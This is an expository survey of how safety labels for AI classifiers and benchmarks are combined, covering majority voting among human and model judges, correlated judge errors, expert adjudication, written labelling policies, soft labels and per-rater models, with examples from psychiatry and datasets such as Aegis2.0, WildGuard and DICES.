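*Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 34,248 prompts and conversations that NVIDIA built to train safety classifiers. Each item received at least three ratings from a pool of twelve raters, who agreed about 74% of the time. The majority decided whether a conversation was safe. An even number of ratings can produce a tie, so anyone who uses the individual ratings needs a rule for ties. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025), which reuses the dataset, counts a tie as unsafe.

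Three raters usually label each item. Three people rated each of the 1,725 prompts and responses in the *WildGuard* (2024) test set. Their kappa was 0.55 on whether the prompt was harmful, 0.50 on whether the response was harmful, and 0.72 on the easier question of whether the model had refused. *AURA-Eval* (2026), an evaluation of how AI agents handle risk, drew three raters for each item from a pool of six and reports an alpha of 0.742. The raters were unanimous on 165 items and split two to one on 67. On another 11 they chose three different labels, so there was no majority and reviewers decided.

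Language models now cast many of the votes. NVIDIA's raters had judged whole conversations, which left open whether the reply to an unsafe prompt was itself harmful, so Ghosh and colleagues had three models vote on the replies. In *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), a test of models that process sound and images, pairs of the five model judges agreed 89.1% of the time (kappa 0.76). The judges' majority vote matched that of three humans on 92.2% of a 500-item sample. Alibaba used a vote among several of its Qwen models to label training data for a safety classifier. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) reports that the vote had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, above 0.9 against human labels.

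Some teams require more than a bare majority. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BabelSafe*, had five models label items in 13 language settings and kept only those on which at least four agreed. This probably removes many wrong labels, but it also removes many of the hardest items, so a classifier's score on the rest may be too high.

The clearest gain from voting is in *PlanGuard* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which labels robots' plans as safe or unsafe. An unsafe plan might turn on a burner and then put napkins beside it. Three different models judged each plan, and three experts relabelled a random 1% of the training set, about 137 plans, without seeing the models' answers. The models' majority matched the experts' consensus on 96.0% of plans, with an F1 of 95.65, while the individual models scored between 89.89 and 91.67. Voting helps most when no single model accounts for most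 of the disagreements, as was the case here. But all three models had received the same hint about the likely hazard, which may explain some of their agreement.

### The arithmetic of independent errors

Suppose that NVIDIA's 74% describes agreement on a simple choice between safe and unsafe. Suppose too that each rater is right with probability *p*, errs equally often in both directions, and errs independently of the others. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

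*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.74

This gives *p* ≈ 0.85. (The equation's other solution, 0.15, would mean that raters are usually wrong, which agreement alone cannot rule out.) A majority vote of three raters is right if all three or exactly two are right, which has probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), or about 94%. With five raters, the figure is about 97%. By the Condorcet jury theorem, if voters are independent and better than chance, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

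Voting helps even more with rare harms. Take a harm present in 1 message in 1,000, and raters who recognise 90% of harmful messages and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones. In a million messages, different voting rules would produce these labels:

| Raters who must flag a message | Harmful messages labelled unsafe (of 1,000) | Harmless messages labelled unsafe (of 999,000) | "Unsafe" labels that are right |
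|---|---|---|---|
| The only rater | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Any one of three | 999 | 29,671 | 3% |
| Two of three | 972 | 298 | 77% |
| All three | 729 | 1 | 99.9% |
| Three of five | 991 | 10 | 99% |

With a single rater, more than nine in ten "unsafe" labels are wrong. A majority vote of three raters removes 97% of the false alarms and finds more of the harmful messages. Having all three raters label every message triples the work, but a team could instead ask two more raters only about the 10,890 messages that the first rater flagged, and keep the label if at least one of them agreed. That adds about 2% to the work, finds 891 of the harmful messages and makes 82% of the "unsafe" labels right.

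The best rule depends on whether it is worse to pass a harmful response or to flag a safe one. A simple majority weighs these mistakes equally, but developers often consider one worse than the other. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, combines several automated evaluators to minimise the number of harmful responses that pass as safe.

### Averages and weighted votes

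For graded scores, the average of several ratings plays the part of the vote. If a single rating has reliability *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* ratings:

reliability of the average = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Major depression had a kappa of 0.28 in the DSM-5 trials. By the Spearman-Brown formula, reliability would rise to 0.54 with three clinicians per patient and 0.80 with ten. For yes-or-no diagnoses, these figures apply to the share of clinicians who said yes. A majority label is slightly less reliable than that share. If half the patients were depressed and clinicians erred equally in both directions, a majority vote of three would reach 0.52.

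Jafari and colleagues found ICCs of 0.09 to 0.30 on the hardest scales. By the same formula, a team would need to average the ratings of about ten psychiatrists on the best of these scales and about 41 on the worst to reach an ICC of 0.80, so panels of three are far too small.

Reliability here means how closely a second panel from the same pool would reproduce the first panel's result. The formula treats everything the raters have in common as a real feature of the item, including a bias such as the New York psychiatrists' broad concept of schizophrenia.

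A plain vote also gives a careful rater and a careless one equal weight. The Dawid–Skene algorithm, which the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, estimates how much to trust each rater without knowing any of the right answers:

1. Guess each item's label from the votes.
2. Treat those guesses as true, and estimate the base rate and how often each rater flags unsafe and safe items.
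3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each item is unsafe.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For example, suppose the algorithm estimates that 20% of items are unsafe. Rater A flags 95% of unsafe items and 2% of safe ones, while B and C each flag 60% of unsafe items and 30% of safe ones. If only A flags an item, the "unsafe" explanation has weight 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.030 and the "safe" explanation has weight 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.008. The item is therefore about 80% likely to be unsafe, although the vote was two to one for "safe". If B and C flag an item and A does not, it is only 5% likely to be unsafe.

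Step 3 multiplies the raters' rates together, which is valid only if the raters err independently. Raters who make the same mistakes often agree with each other, so the algorithm may assign them high accuracy and give them more weight.

### When raters make the same mistakes

Raters who agree 74% of the time may be 95% accurate on 60% of items and guessing on the other 40%. A vote of three would then be right about 80% of the time, not 94%, and a larger panel would hardly improve on that, because a majority of random guesses is still right only half the time. Voting makes the labels worse when most raters misread a certain kind of item. If each rater has a 40% chance of being right about coded slang for self-harm, a vote of three is right 35% of the time and a vote of five 32%.

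Shared errors do the most damage when the harm is rare. Suppose that 1 harmless message in 1,000, perhaps a song lyric about death, misleads every rater, and that all other errors are still independent. Each rater still flags 1% of harmless messages. But the vote of three now labels about 1,240 harmless messages unsafe instead of 298, and the share of its "unsafe" labels that are right falls from 77% to 44%. Even a very large panel of such raters could not raise that share much above 50%.

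Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far model judges share their errors. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 pairs that 100 people had already labelled. If *ρ* is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a panel of *k* judges carries about as much information as this many independent ones:

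effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

The correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right on 72.0% of pairs, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time. Dawid–Skene weighting did slightly worse than the plain vote on this dataset (70.7%) and slightly better on one of the three others (89.5% against 88.7%).

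The experiment counted an answer as wrong if it differed from what most of the 100 people had chosen. Some pairs were ambiguous, so if nine models shared a defensible minority reading, their answers would count as nine errors. But Kohli also ran the panel on RewardBench, a dataset with a fixed correct choice between two responses, and the nine judges again provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

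Majority voting can fail to improve accuracy on safety judgements too. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better response in 300 pairs from a safety dataset. Individually, the models were right 71% of the time on average. Their majority vote would have been right about 80% of the time if their errors had been independent, but it was right only 68% of the time. The three votes were equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes, even though the models came from three competing companies.

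Judges can also share a bias. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four model judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician when judging whether medical answers were appropriate, and three were also more lenient than the clinicians' consensus. Adding judges did not bring the panel's judgments closer to the clinicians'. Requiring unanimity looked better than requiring a majority, though the comparison covered only 50 answers.

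### Who is on the panel

A majority label also depends on which judges the team chose. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), three AI models checked the same chatbot answers for a refusal, a warning or advice to be careful, and the majority verdict became the label. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 48.8% of answers, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 36.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 26.2%. A panel with a second judge that flagged as often as GPT-6.1 Sol could have produced many more positive labels.

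*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) used three model judges to test whether a software patch made chatbots safer. The judges were unanimous on only 22.4% of about 276,000 items, and pairs of them agreed between 36% and 54% of the time. Those figures imply that a two-to-one vote decided about 72% of the labels. On the remaining 6% or so, all three judges differed, and the label was chosen by a fixed priority order based on the judges' size. When Han and Takahashi rescored the same responses with one judge at a time, the patch's apparent effect on safety sometimes changed from positive to negative. They took this as a reason to rely on the committee. It is a good reason not to rely on one judge, but it also suggests that a different committee might have reversed the result.

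*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful election posts, found that crowdworkers' demographics affected how they applied the labels. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) point out that the people affected by a system are usually not the ones who label its data, and argue that they should have a say in which labels to use and whose judgement to trust. If raters disagree because they hold different standards, not because some make mistakes, a majority vote picks the standard most common among the raters the team happened to hire.

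### Larger and more varied panels

Defenders of voting can reply that these problems come from the choice of raters, which a team can change. Adding more raters of the same kind helps little. At Kohli's correlation of 0.39, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones, and five already provide most of that.

Majority vote works better with a mix of different kinds of judge. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the panel's effective votes on RewardBench doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. Its accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, although the small models were right only 66% of the time on their own. Part of that gain may come from having an odd number of judges, because ties counted as errors. A vote among just GPT, Claude and Grok was more accurate, at 93.3%. On the safety pairs, the mixed panel's vote was the most accurate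 of any they tested, but it was right on only 71.3% of them.

People's errors may be more independent of one another than models' errors are. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. The comparison favours humans, because it treats the answer most humans chose as correct, so a mistake that most people make would not count as an error.

Defenders can also point out that shared errors affect every method of combining the same ratings, and that more elaborate methods have rarely beaten a simple count. Hossain and colleagues designed two rules that allow for correlated judges and compared them with a 75% supermajority and a plain majority. They used 100 human-labelled examples from each of eight factual-accuracy datasets to choose the best rule, and plain majority won on all eight. A team with money to spare would probably gain more from different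 raters, or from a small set of labels it has good reason to trust, than from a more complex formula. It could not produce those trusted labels by having the same raters vote again.

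## The case for adjudication and stricter definitions

Advocates of adjudication treat disagreement among raters as a sign that the definition is vague or the evidence incomplete. They would tighten the definition, give raters more information, and settle any remaining disagreement through discussion or a senior rater's decision.

Close votes leave the most room for improvement. Suppose again that three raters err independently and are each right 85% of the time. They split two to one on about 38% of items. In a split, one right vote and one wrong vote cancel out, so the majority is right only as often as a single rater, 85% of the time. If a reviewer settled every split and was right 95% of the time, the dataset's overall accuracy would rise from 94% to about 98%. A reviewer who was right only 85% of the time on splits would not improve accuracy. Adjudication is therefore worthwhile only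 if discussion, extra evidence or greater expertise makes people more accurate on the hard items. It can't correct an item that all three raters label wrongly, because the reviewer sees only splits.

### Explicit criteria and best-estimate diagnosis

Psychiatrists started by replacing the loose descriptions in DSM-II with explicit criteria. In DSM-5, a diagnosis of major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms during the same two weeks, and one of the five must be low mood or loss of interest. If two clinicians disagree, they can go through the list and find the symptom they judged differently. A safety team can do the same if its policy replaces "the response is harmful" with narrower questions, such as whether the response describes a method of self-harm.

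Explicit criteria alone were not enough to make clinicians agree, since major depression had a kappa of only 0.28 in the DSM-5 trials. Clinicians still have to judge how tired a patient must be for fatigue to count, and a patient may mention insomnia to one clinician but not another. Clinicians in the DSM-III trial agreed less when they interviewed the patient separately than when they judged the same interview, so some of their disagreement probably came from hearing different things.

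Best-estimate diagnosis addresses this lack of shared information. Eijsbroek, Kjell and colleagues (2025), in *The LEADING guideline*, trace it to the psychiatrist James Leckman and colleagues, who had expert clinicians read medical records and relatives' accounts as well as interviews before agreeing on a diagnosis. Robert Spitzer then proposed LEAD ("longitudinal, expert, all data") as a standard for checking a new structured interview. Under LEAD, experts follow the patient over time and use every available source before they decide.

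*Diagnostic validity of the MINI-KID disorder classifications*, a Swedish study of a diagnostic interview for children, shows how adjudication works in practice. Six senior psychiatrists and psychologists, with an average of 24 years' experience, first practised on three patients' records. Six months after a child's first visit, two of them noted the initial diagnoses and read the whole record. Each chose diagnoses independently, then the pair discussed the case and went back to the record until they agreed. The researchers had planned to bring all the assessors together for any case a pair could not settle, but they never needed to.

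The evidence takes a long time to collect. *Diagnostic efficiency and validity of the DSM-oriented Child Behavior Checklist*, another Swedish study, required each patient's record to cover at least six months after the first interview and to include three more visits, significant information from a teacher, or an assessment by a senior clinician. On average, the records supplied new diagnostic information over 1.2 years.

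### How reliable consensus diagnoses are

Experts who share this much evidence can agree very well. For *Screening efficiency of the Mood and Feelings Questionnaire (MFQ)*, two senior authors tested the LEAD procedure blind on 30 randomly chosen cases. They agreed completely on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), behaviour disorders and anxiety disorders, and had a kappa of 0.92 for depressive disorders. With 30 cases, a kappa of 0.92 means they disagreed about only one patient, because two disagreements would have lowered it to 0.87 or less.

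This result doesn't show that LEAD would have raised agreement on major depression in the DSM-5 trials from 0.28 to 0.92. The two authors judged broad groups of disorders, and they worked from records that already included a structured interview. They also worked on the same project, so they may have shared habits that another team would lack.

The unanimous consensus in the MINI-KID study is weaker evidence of reliability, because each pair kept talking until they agreed. A different pair might have agreed on a different diagnosis. Researchers can test for this by giving the same cases to two separate panels. *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of an ear disorder, divided six experts into two panels and assigned the same 20 patients to both. It also withheld the results of nearly all the tests under evaluation, so they could not influence the diagnosis used to judge those tests. In the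 Child Behavior Checklist study, by contrast, the LEAD assessors could see the original interview, so their diagnosis was not an independent check on it.

Eijsbroek and colleagues warn that using LEAD does not guarantee validity, because validity depends on how well a team carries out the method. They drew up 20 reporting standards and applied them to 30 randomly selected studies that used LEAD or a similar method. On average, the studies left a third of the standards unreported. Readers of such studies often cannot tell how the experts reached their "best estimate". Users of a safety dataset have the same problem when its labels are described only as "expert-adjudicated".

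LEAD combines extra evidence with discussion, but a team can use one without the other. In *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses*, two or three psychotherapists assessed each participant from a detailed report that included survey answers, an interview and clinical history. The researchers averaged the psychotherapists' assessments and used the average to test a language-based assessment tool.

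Safety teams usually lack longitudinal evidence. One psychiatrist in Jafari and colleagues' study said that a reassuring reply may feel supportive now but delay treatment for years. Another said that raters had to imagine the user, and might each imagine a different person. A company could show its adjudicators the rest of the conversation or, with privacy safeguards, the user's later conversations. Otherwise the adjudicators have only the text the first raters disagreed about.

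### A policy that raters apply whatever their own view

The AI counterpart to explicit diagnostic criteria is a label policy that raters must follow even when they disagree with it. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) called this prescriptive annotation in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In descriptive annotation, raters instead give their own opinions, which suits research into how people's views differ. Disagreement in a prescriptive project is "a call to action" because either a rater misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines need improvement.

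Röttger and colleagues tested how much difference the instructions make. They randomly assigned 60 raters to three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

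The agreement figures and kappas imply that raters with the detailed guidelines called about 17% of posts hateful, compared with about 20% in the other two groups, so the base rate doesn't explain the difference in agreement. The guidelines mainly changed how consistently raters chose the same posts.

The short definition had no visible benefit. Raters who received it disagreed about much the same posts as those who gave their personal views, which suggests that they too relied on their own opinions. A policy that defines "encouragement of self-harm" in one sentence may fail too. However, the experiment tested only one set of detailed guidelines. The high agreement shows that raters could follow those guidelines, but it doesn't show that the guidelines defined hate speech well.

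Röttger and colleagues recommend the prescriptive approach for content moderation, where a company needs a model that applies its own rules, and *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends it too. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that no guidelines cover every case and that even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. They add that raters need time to learn a complex policy and can remain biased despite explicit instructions.

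Teams can use disagreements to improve the policy before the main round of labelling. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) studied chatbot replies to messages that described delusions or hallucinations. They consulted three clinical psychologists and two psychiatrists, tried out their criteria on three set-aside messages, and refined the definitions where agreement between raters was poor. The final criteria were seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply validated the delusion and whether it failed to suggest professional help.

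### Three adjudication protocols

After the policy is ready, raters usually label items independently, and adjudicators then resolve the disagreements. Projects differ in which disagreements they send to adjudication and who decides them. *SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for AI tutors. One risk it covers is that the tutor gives away the answer and the student learns nothing. Raters checked whether each test question targeted the intended risk. The table compares the crowdworker stage of that project with two others.

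| | *AURA-Eval* | Hazra and colleagues (crowdworkers) | Reese and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters per item | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| When adjudication is needed | All three differ | All three differ | The two differ |
| Who decides | Calibration reviewers | A senior researcher | The two raters together |
| Share adjudicated | 11 of 243 (4.5%) | 152 of 3,600 (4.2%) | At most about 10% |
| Original ratings | Kept separately | Not stated | Not stated |

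The last share is an estimate from the raters' kappa. Reese and colleagues' two raters each made 448 yes-or-no judgements and had a kappa of 0.80. At that kappa, they can have disagreed on at most about 10% of the judgements, or roughly 45.

Adjudication seems to take little work in the first two projects because a majority vote had already settled most disagreements. In AURA-Eval, the raters disagreed on 78 of 243 items (32%). If its reviewers had examined every disagreement, as Reese and colleagues' raters did, they would have had seven times as many items to settle. The reviewers also never had to decide whether an agent's action was safe, because three raters choosing between "safe" and "unsafe" always produce a majority. All 11 cases the reviewers settled concerned questions with more than two possible answers.

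The adjudicators' expertise varied too. Hazra and colleagues used a senior researcher in learning sciences. Reese and colleagues' two raters had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training, and they resolved their disagreements without a third person. They could catch a misread sentence by discussing it, but had no one to correct them if they both misunderstood how psychosis works.

AURA-Eval keeps the best records of the three. It stores the final labels separately from the individual ratings, so later users can still calculate agreement or combine the ratings in another way. If a team overwrites the individual ratings after discussion, its raters will appear to have agreed perfectly.

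Adjudicators sometimes find that the item itself is at fault. The AURA-Eval team dropped eight of its 251 sampled items. Four had no clear user request, so the team also removed similar scenarios throughout the benchmark. The other four had more than one defensible label. Removing faulty items improves a test, but removing those with several reasonable answers makes it less like real traffic. Hazra and colleagues often kept such items. Of their 1,500 questions, 57 passed a check of subject matter but failed a later check of the risk they targeted. The senior researcher removed 21 that missed the intended risk, and kept and flagged 36 that fitted more than one category.

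### Adjudicated and voted labels in medicine

Doctors in other specialties also use panels to settle diagnoses. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) explain in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* that most conditions have no single, error-free test. The review *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies* reports wide differences in procedure, so "panel diagnosis" may mean anything from a quick vote to a long discussion.

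The best-known comparison of adjudication with majority vote is *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards for Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Diabetic Retinopathy* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2018), which used eye photographs showing retinal damage caused by diabetes. Retinal specialists graded the images independently, then discussed their disagreements to reach a consensus. When the consensus differed from the majority vote, the most common reason, in 36% of cases, was a missed microaneurysm (a tiny bulge in a blood vessel), followed by image artefacts (20%) and misclassified bleeding (16%). Measured against the consensus, a majority vote of general ophthalmologists missed about 16% of the cases that were moderate or worse.

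The comparison counts the consensus as correct, so it cannot prove that the consensus was more accurate than the vote. But the reasons for the changes are persuasive. A specialist can point out a microaneurysm to two colleagues who overlooked it, and they can look again and see it. Safety raters make similar mistakes when they skim a long conversation and miss the line where a user mentions having bought pills. Adjudication clearly handles these errors better than a vote, because one rater who noticed the line can persuade two who did not. It is less clear what a rater could point to in a dispute about whether a reply was too cold.

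### Conformity, principle and missing answers

Jafari and colleagues doubt, for three reasons, that adjudication could have resolved the disagreements among their three psychiatrists. The first is the risk of conformity. The psychiatrists had already spent 90 minutes discussing the rating scales and practice examples. Much longer discussion might have led them to a shared view, and their ratings would then have reflected the group's influence more than their own independent judgement.

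Conformity is a risk, especially if a senior colleague speaks first. However, the study did not test whether longer discussion would have led raters to conform, and Jafari and colleagues accept that further calibration might have reduced some of the differences. Teams can limit the risk by collecting and keeping independent ratings before discussion, and by sending some items to a second panel. If two panels that never met reach the same conclusions, pressure within one group is unlikely to explain the agreement.

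Second, some differences are matters of principle. One psychiatrist gave high marks for boundaries only to replies that explicitly said they came from an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough for a reply to recommend professional help without claiming to be therapy. Both had understood the task and agreed about what the reply contained, so rereading it would not help. Jafari and colleagues argue that adjudication would have forced one of them to abandon a clinical philosophy.

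The third reason is that there may be no correct answer for discussion to reveal. As one of the psychiatrists put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." If adjudicators still produce a single label, people who use the dataset may mistake a compromise for a fact. Under LEAD, a patient's later symptoms can show that an early diagnosis was wrong, but a safety team rarely finds out what happened to the user.

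### Why a classifier needs one stated policy

The main reply to these objections is that a company can't avoid choosing a policy. A classifier that blocks messages must either block a given message or let it through. Combining ratings by arithmetic doesn't remove the choice. Jafari and colleagues themselves describe averaging as a policy decision, because the average of two clinical approaches may match neither. A written policy at least shows people what the company chose. Röttger and colleagues argue that this creates accountability, because outsiders can examine and challenge the policy.

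A written policy can also let raters agree on a label without giving up their clinical philosophies. Suppose it requires every reply about suicide to state that the chatbot is an AI. Both psychiatrists could check for that statement and would probably agree almost every time, even if one of them thought the rule unnecessary. The people who write the policy, rather than the raters, would argue about whether the rule is a good one.

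Those people need not all be psychiatrists. Jafari and colleagues point out that patients, carers and peer support workers may have different views of what a chatbot should do, and that the choice affects some users more than others. Strict boundaries may reduce overreliance on chatbots but drive away people who have little access to other care. Röttger and colleagues warn that a policy can leave out minority views if marginalised people don't help write it.

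The policy also replaces many questions that seem to have no correct answer, such as "Was this a good reply?", with ones that usually do, such as "Did this reply suggest professional help?" Reese and colleagues compared AI judges with their human consensus on each criterion. Their best judge had a kappa of 1.00 on whether a reply had failed to suggest professional help, and the majority of three judges had 0.97. The majority's kappa was only 0.34 on whether a reply had embellished a delusion. Reese and colleagues suggest that embellishment is harder to define by observable features.

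With stricter definitions, a team risks choosing criteria because they are easy to check. A reply can include a crisis line and a disclaimer but be so cold that the user closes the chat. One of Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists considered this a serious failure. Clinicians could also reject a precise criterion on clinical grounds, even if raters apply it with perfect agreement. For example, Reese and colleagues count it against a reply if it challenges or questions a delusion, but they also cite guidance that clinicians should encourage patients to re-evaluate their beliefs and consider other explanations.

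Adjudicators can weaken the policy if they settle disputes of principle without writing down the rule they used. The same dispute will return with the next similar item, and another reviewer may decide it differently. A team can prevent this by adding each rule to the policy and relabelling the earlier items it affects.

Raters will still disagree on some questions even with a careful policy. Jafari and colleagues recommend measuring reliability separately for each dimension before deciding how to combine the ratings. If raters still disagree about empathy after several revisions of its definition, an adjudicated label for empathy will mostly reflect the opinion of whoever made the final decision.

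## The case for soft labels and models of individual raters

A team can also record such a dispute without settling it. Supporters of soft labels regard a split among competent raters as information about the item. In their view, majority vote and adjudication both discard that information, so a classifier cannot learn from it.

### From CrowdTruth to perspectivism

Aroyo and Welty made an early version of the argument in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015). They had asked people how two medical terms in a sentence were related. Everyone found a treatment relation in a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. People disagreed about another sentence, on the use of DDT against typhus-carrying insects while antibiotics were scarce, which implies that antibiotics treat typhus without stating it. The disagreement showed that the sentence was vague, and Aroyo and Welty concluded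 that disagreement "is not noise but signal". Their method, CrowdTruth, records how many people chose each answer.

Aroyo and Welty also distrust detailed guidelines, which sharply raised agreement in Röttger and colleagues' experiment. They argue that increasingly precise rules remove disagreement without improving the labels. In one project, raters had to treat geographic relations as fixed, so a sentence about Monica Lewinsky getting away from the chaos in the capital counted as evidence that she was in the capital. This example doesn't show that precise rules are usually bad, and the rule could have been changed.

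Plank (2022) gave the phenomenon its current name in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the two sides cannot both be right. The term excludes plain errors, such as lapses of attention. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (2021) set out the programme of the perspectivist school, which wants developers to preserve raters' differing judgements instead of reducing them to a consensus. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) take the strongest position in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, arguing that when raters legitimately disagree, the distribution of their votes is the correct training target. However, a vote count alone can't show which disagreements are legitimate.

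### Training on vote shares

A classifier gives each label a probability. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its probabilities are from the target. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is calculated by multiplying each label's target share by the natural logarithm of its predicted probability, adding up the results and reversing the sign.

Suppose two of three raters call a reply unsafe, and the classifier gives "unsafe" a probability of *q*. With a hard label the target is 1 for "unsafe" and 0 for "safe", so the loss is −ln *q*. With a soft label it is

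loss = −(2/3) ln *q* − (1/3) ln(1 − *q*)

| Predicted probability of "unsafe" | Loss, hard label | Loss, soft label | KL divergence from soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.54 | 0.91 |

With the hard label, the loss keeps falling as the classifier becomes more certain. With the soft label, the loss is lowest at 0.67, and a prediction of 0.99 has a much higher loss than a prediction of 0.5. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another common loss, is the cross-entropy minus its lowest possible value, which is 0.64 here. That value depends only on the raters, so training with either loss pushes the classifier in the same direction.

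Developers don't need special software to train on soft labels. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) shows that the soft-label loss equals the average loss from picking one rater's vote at random and treating it as a hard label. If two of three raters vote "unsafe" and the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.90, the loss is 0.11 for each "unsafe" vote and 2.30 for the "safe" vote, for an average of 0.84. A team can therefore feed the individual votes in turn to an ordinary training program. In the paper's image experiments, this worked slightly better than soft labels when each image had only a few votes.

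Soft labels appear to help because they carry information about particular items, not only because they make a classifier less confident. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) compares real vote shares with label smoothing on sentence pairs that were each labelled by 100 people. Smoothing adds the same uncertainty to every item. In a safety dataset, it would turn every hard "unsafe" label into, say, 0.95 unsafe and 0.05 safe. Models trained on real vote shares were clearly better than those trained on hard labels at identifying the pairs people disagreed about, while smoothing gave no improvement.

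### A separate prediction for each rater

A vote share doesn't show which raters disagreed. If equal numbers of psychiatrists from New York and London had diagnosed the same patients in the 1960s, a soft label of 0.5 for schizophrenia could have hidden that nearly all the votes for it came from New York.

One of the three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study gave 332 of 360 replies a score of 2 out of 5 for boundaries. This psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that another, more lenient psychiatrist gave a 4. Averaging the two scores to 3 would match neither psychiatrist, but a model that always predicted 2 for the stricter one would be right 92% of the time.

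The simplest way to model raters separately is to train one classifier for each, an approach that Muscato, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap*, mention in their review of earlier work. Each classifier then learns from only one person's ratings. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, describe a more economical design by Aida Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, in which the raters share most of one network:

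1. The shared part converts the text into a list of numbers that represent its content.
2. A small output layer for each rater converts those numbers into the probability that this rater would say "unsafe".
3. The loss counts only the raters who labelled the item.
4. For a new item, the model predicts every rater's label, and the developer can count the predictions, average them or compare them.

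Muscato and colleagues tried to avoid this training by asking four small open language models to consider several perspectives. The instruction helped the models predict the combined label, but they had trouble reproducing the differences between individual raters.

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) let the developer choose whose predicted votes count. They used 107,620 social media comments, each scored by five people for toxicity from 0 to 4. Many of the 17,280 raters had scored only 20 comments, so the model predicts a rater's score for a new comment partly from the rater's gender, race, politics and other characteristics, and from the scores of similar people. The developer describes a jury, such as six women and six men with certain backgrounds. The software draws many juries that fit the description, averages the predicted scores within each, and takes the median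 of those averages. It can also find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse the verdict.

Eighteen moderators of online communities used the system to design juries. Their juries had 2.9 times the dataset's share of non-white people and 31.5 times its share of non-binary people. These juries changed 14% of the classifications. The model's predictions for individual jurors were off by an average of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts one score for everybody. An error of 0.62 is still large if a comment counts as toxic from a score of 1, and averaging over twelve jurors removes only the errors they don't share. Prediction errors may therefore have caused some of the changed classifications.

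Three psychiatrists are too few to draw a jury from. Jafari and colleagues propose instead that experts declare their clinical framework before they start rating. In interviews after the rating, one psychiatrist seemed to put avoiding harm first, another to care most about whether the user would seek help, and the third to emphasise cultural context. If raters declared their frameworks, a dataset could record that a 4 came from a safety-first rater and a 2 from a culturally focused one. A crisis hotline could then give more weight to the framework that suits its callers. Developers of a general chatbot can't do this so easily, because they don't know who will write next or in what state.

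The study had only one psychiatrist per framework, so differences that appear to come from the frameworks could come from the individuals. Two safety-first psychiatrists might disagree as much as any other pair, in which case knowing a rater's declared framework would be of little use to developers. A team could test this by recruiting several raters for each framework and checking whether they agree more with one another than with raters who hold other frameworks.

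### DICES: a hundred opinions on one conversation

Research on these methods needs many more raters per item than most safety datasets have. Aroyo and colleagues' DICES ("Diversity In Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety"), published in 2023, was an important exception. Its raters judged the last reply in conversations of up to five turns, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies.

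| | DICES-350 | DICES-990 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 350 | 990 |
| Raters | 123, all in the US | 173, in the US and India |
| Ratings per conversation | 123 | 60–70 |
| Safety questions | 16 | 24 |
| Raters excluded for poor work | 19 | 13 |

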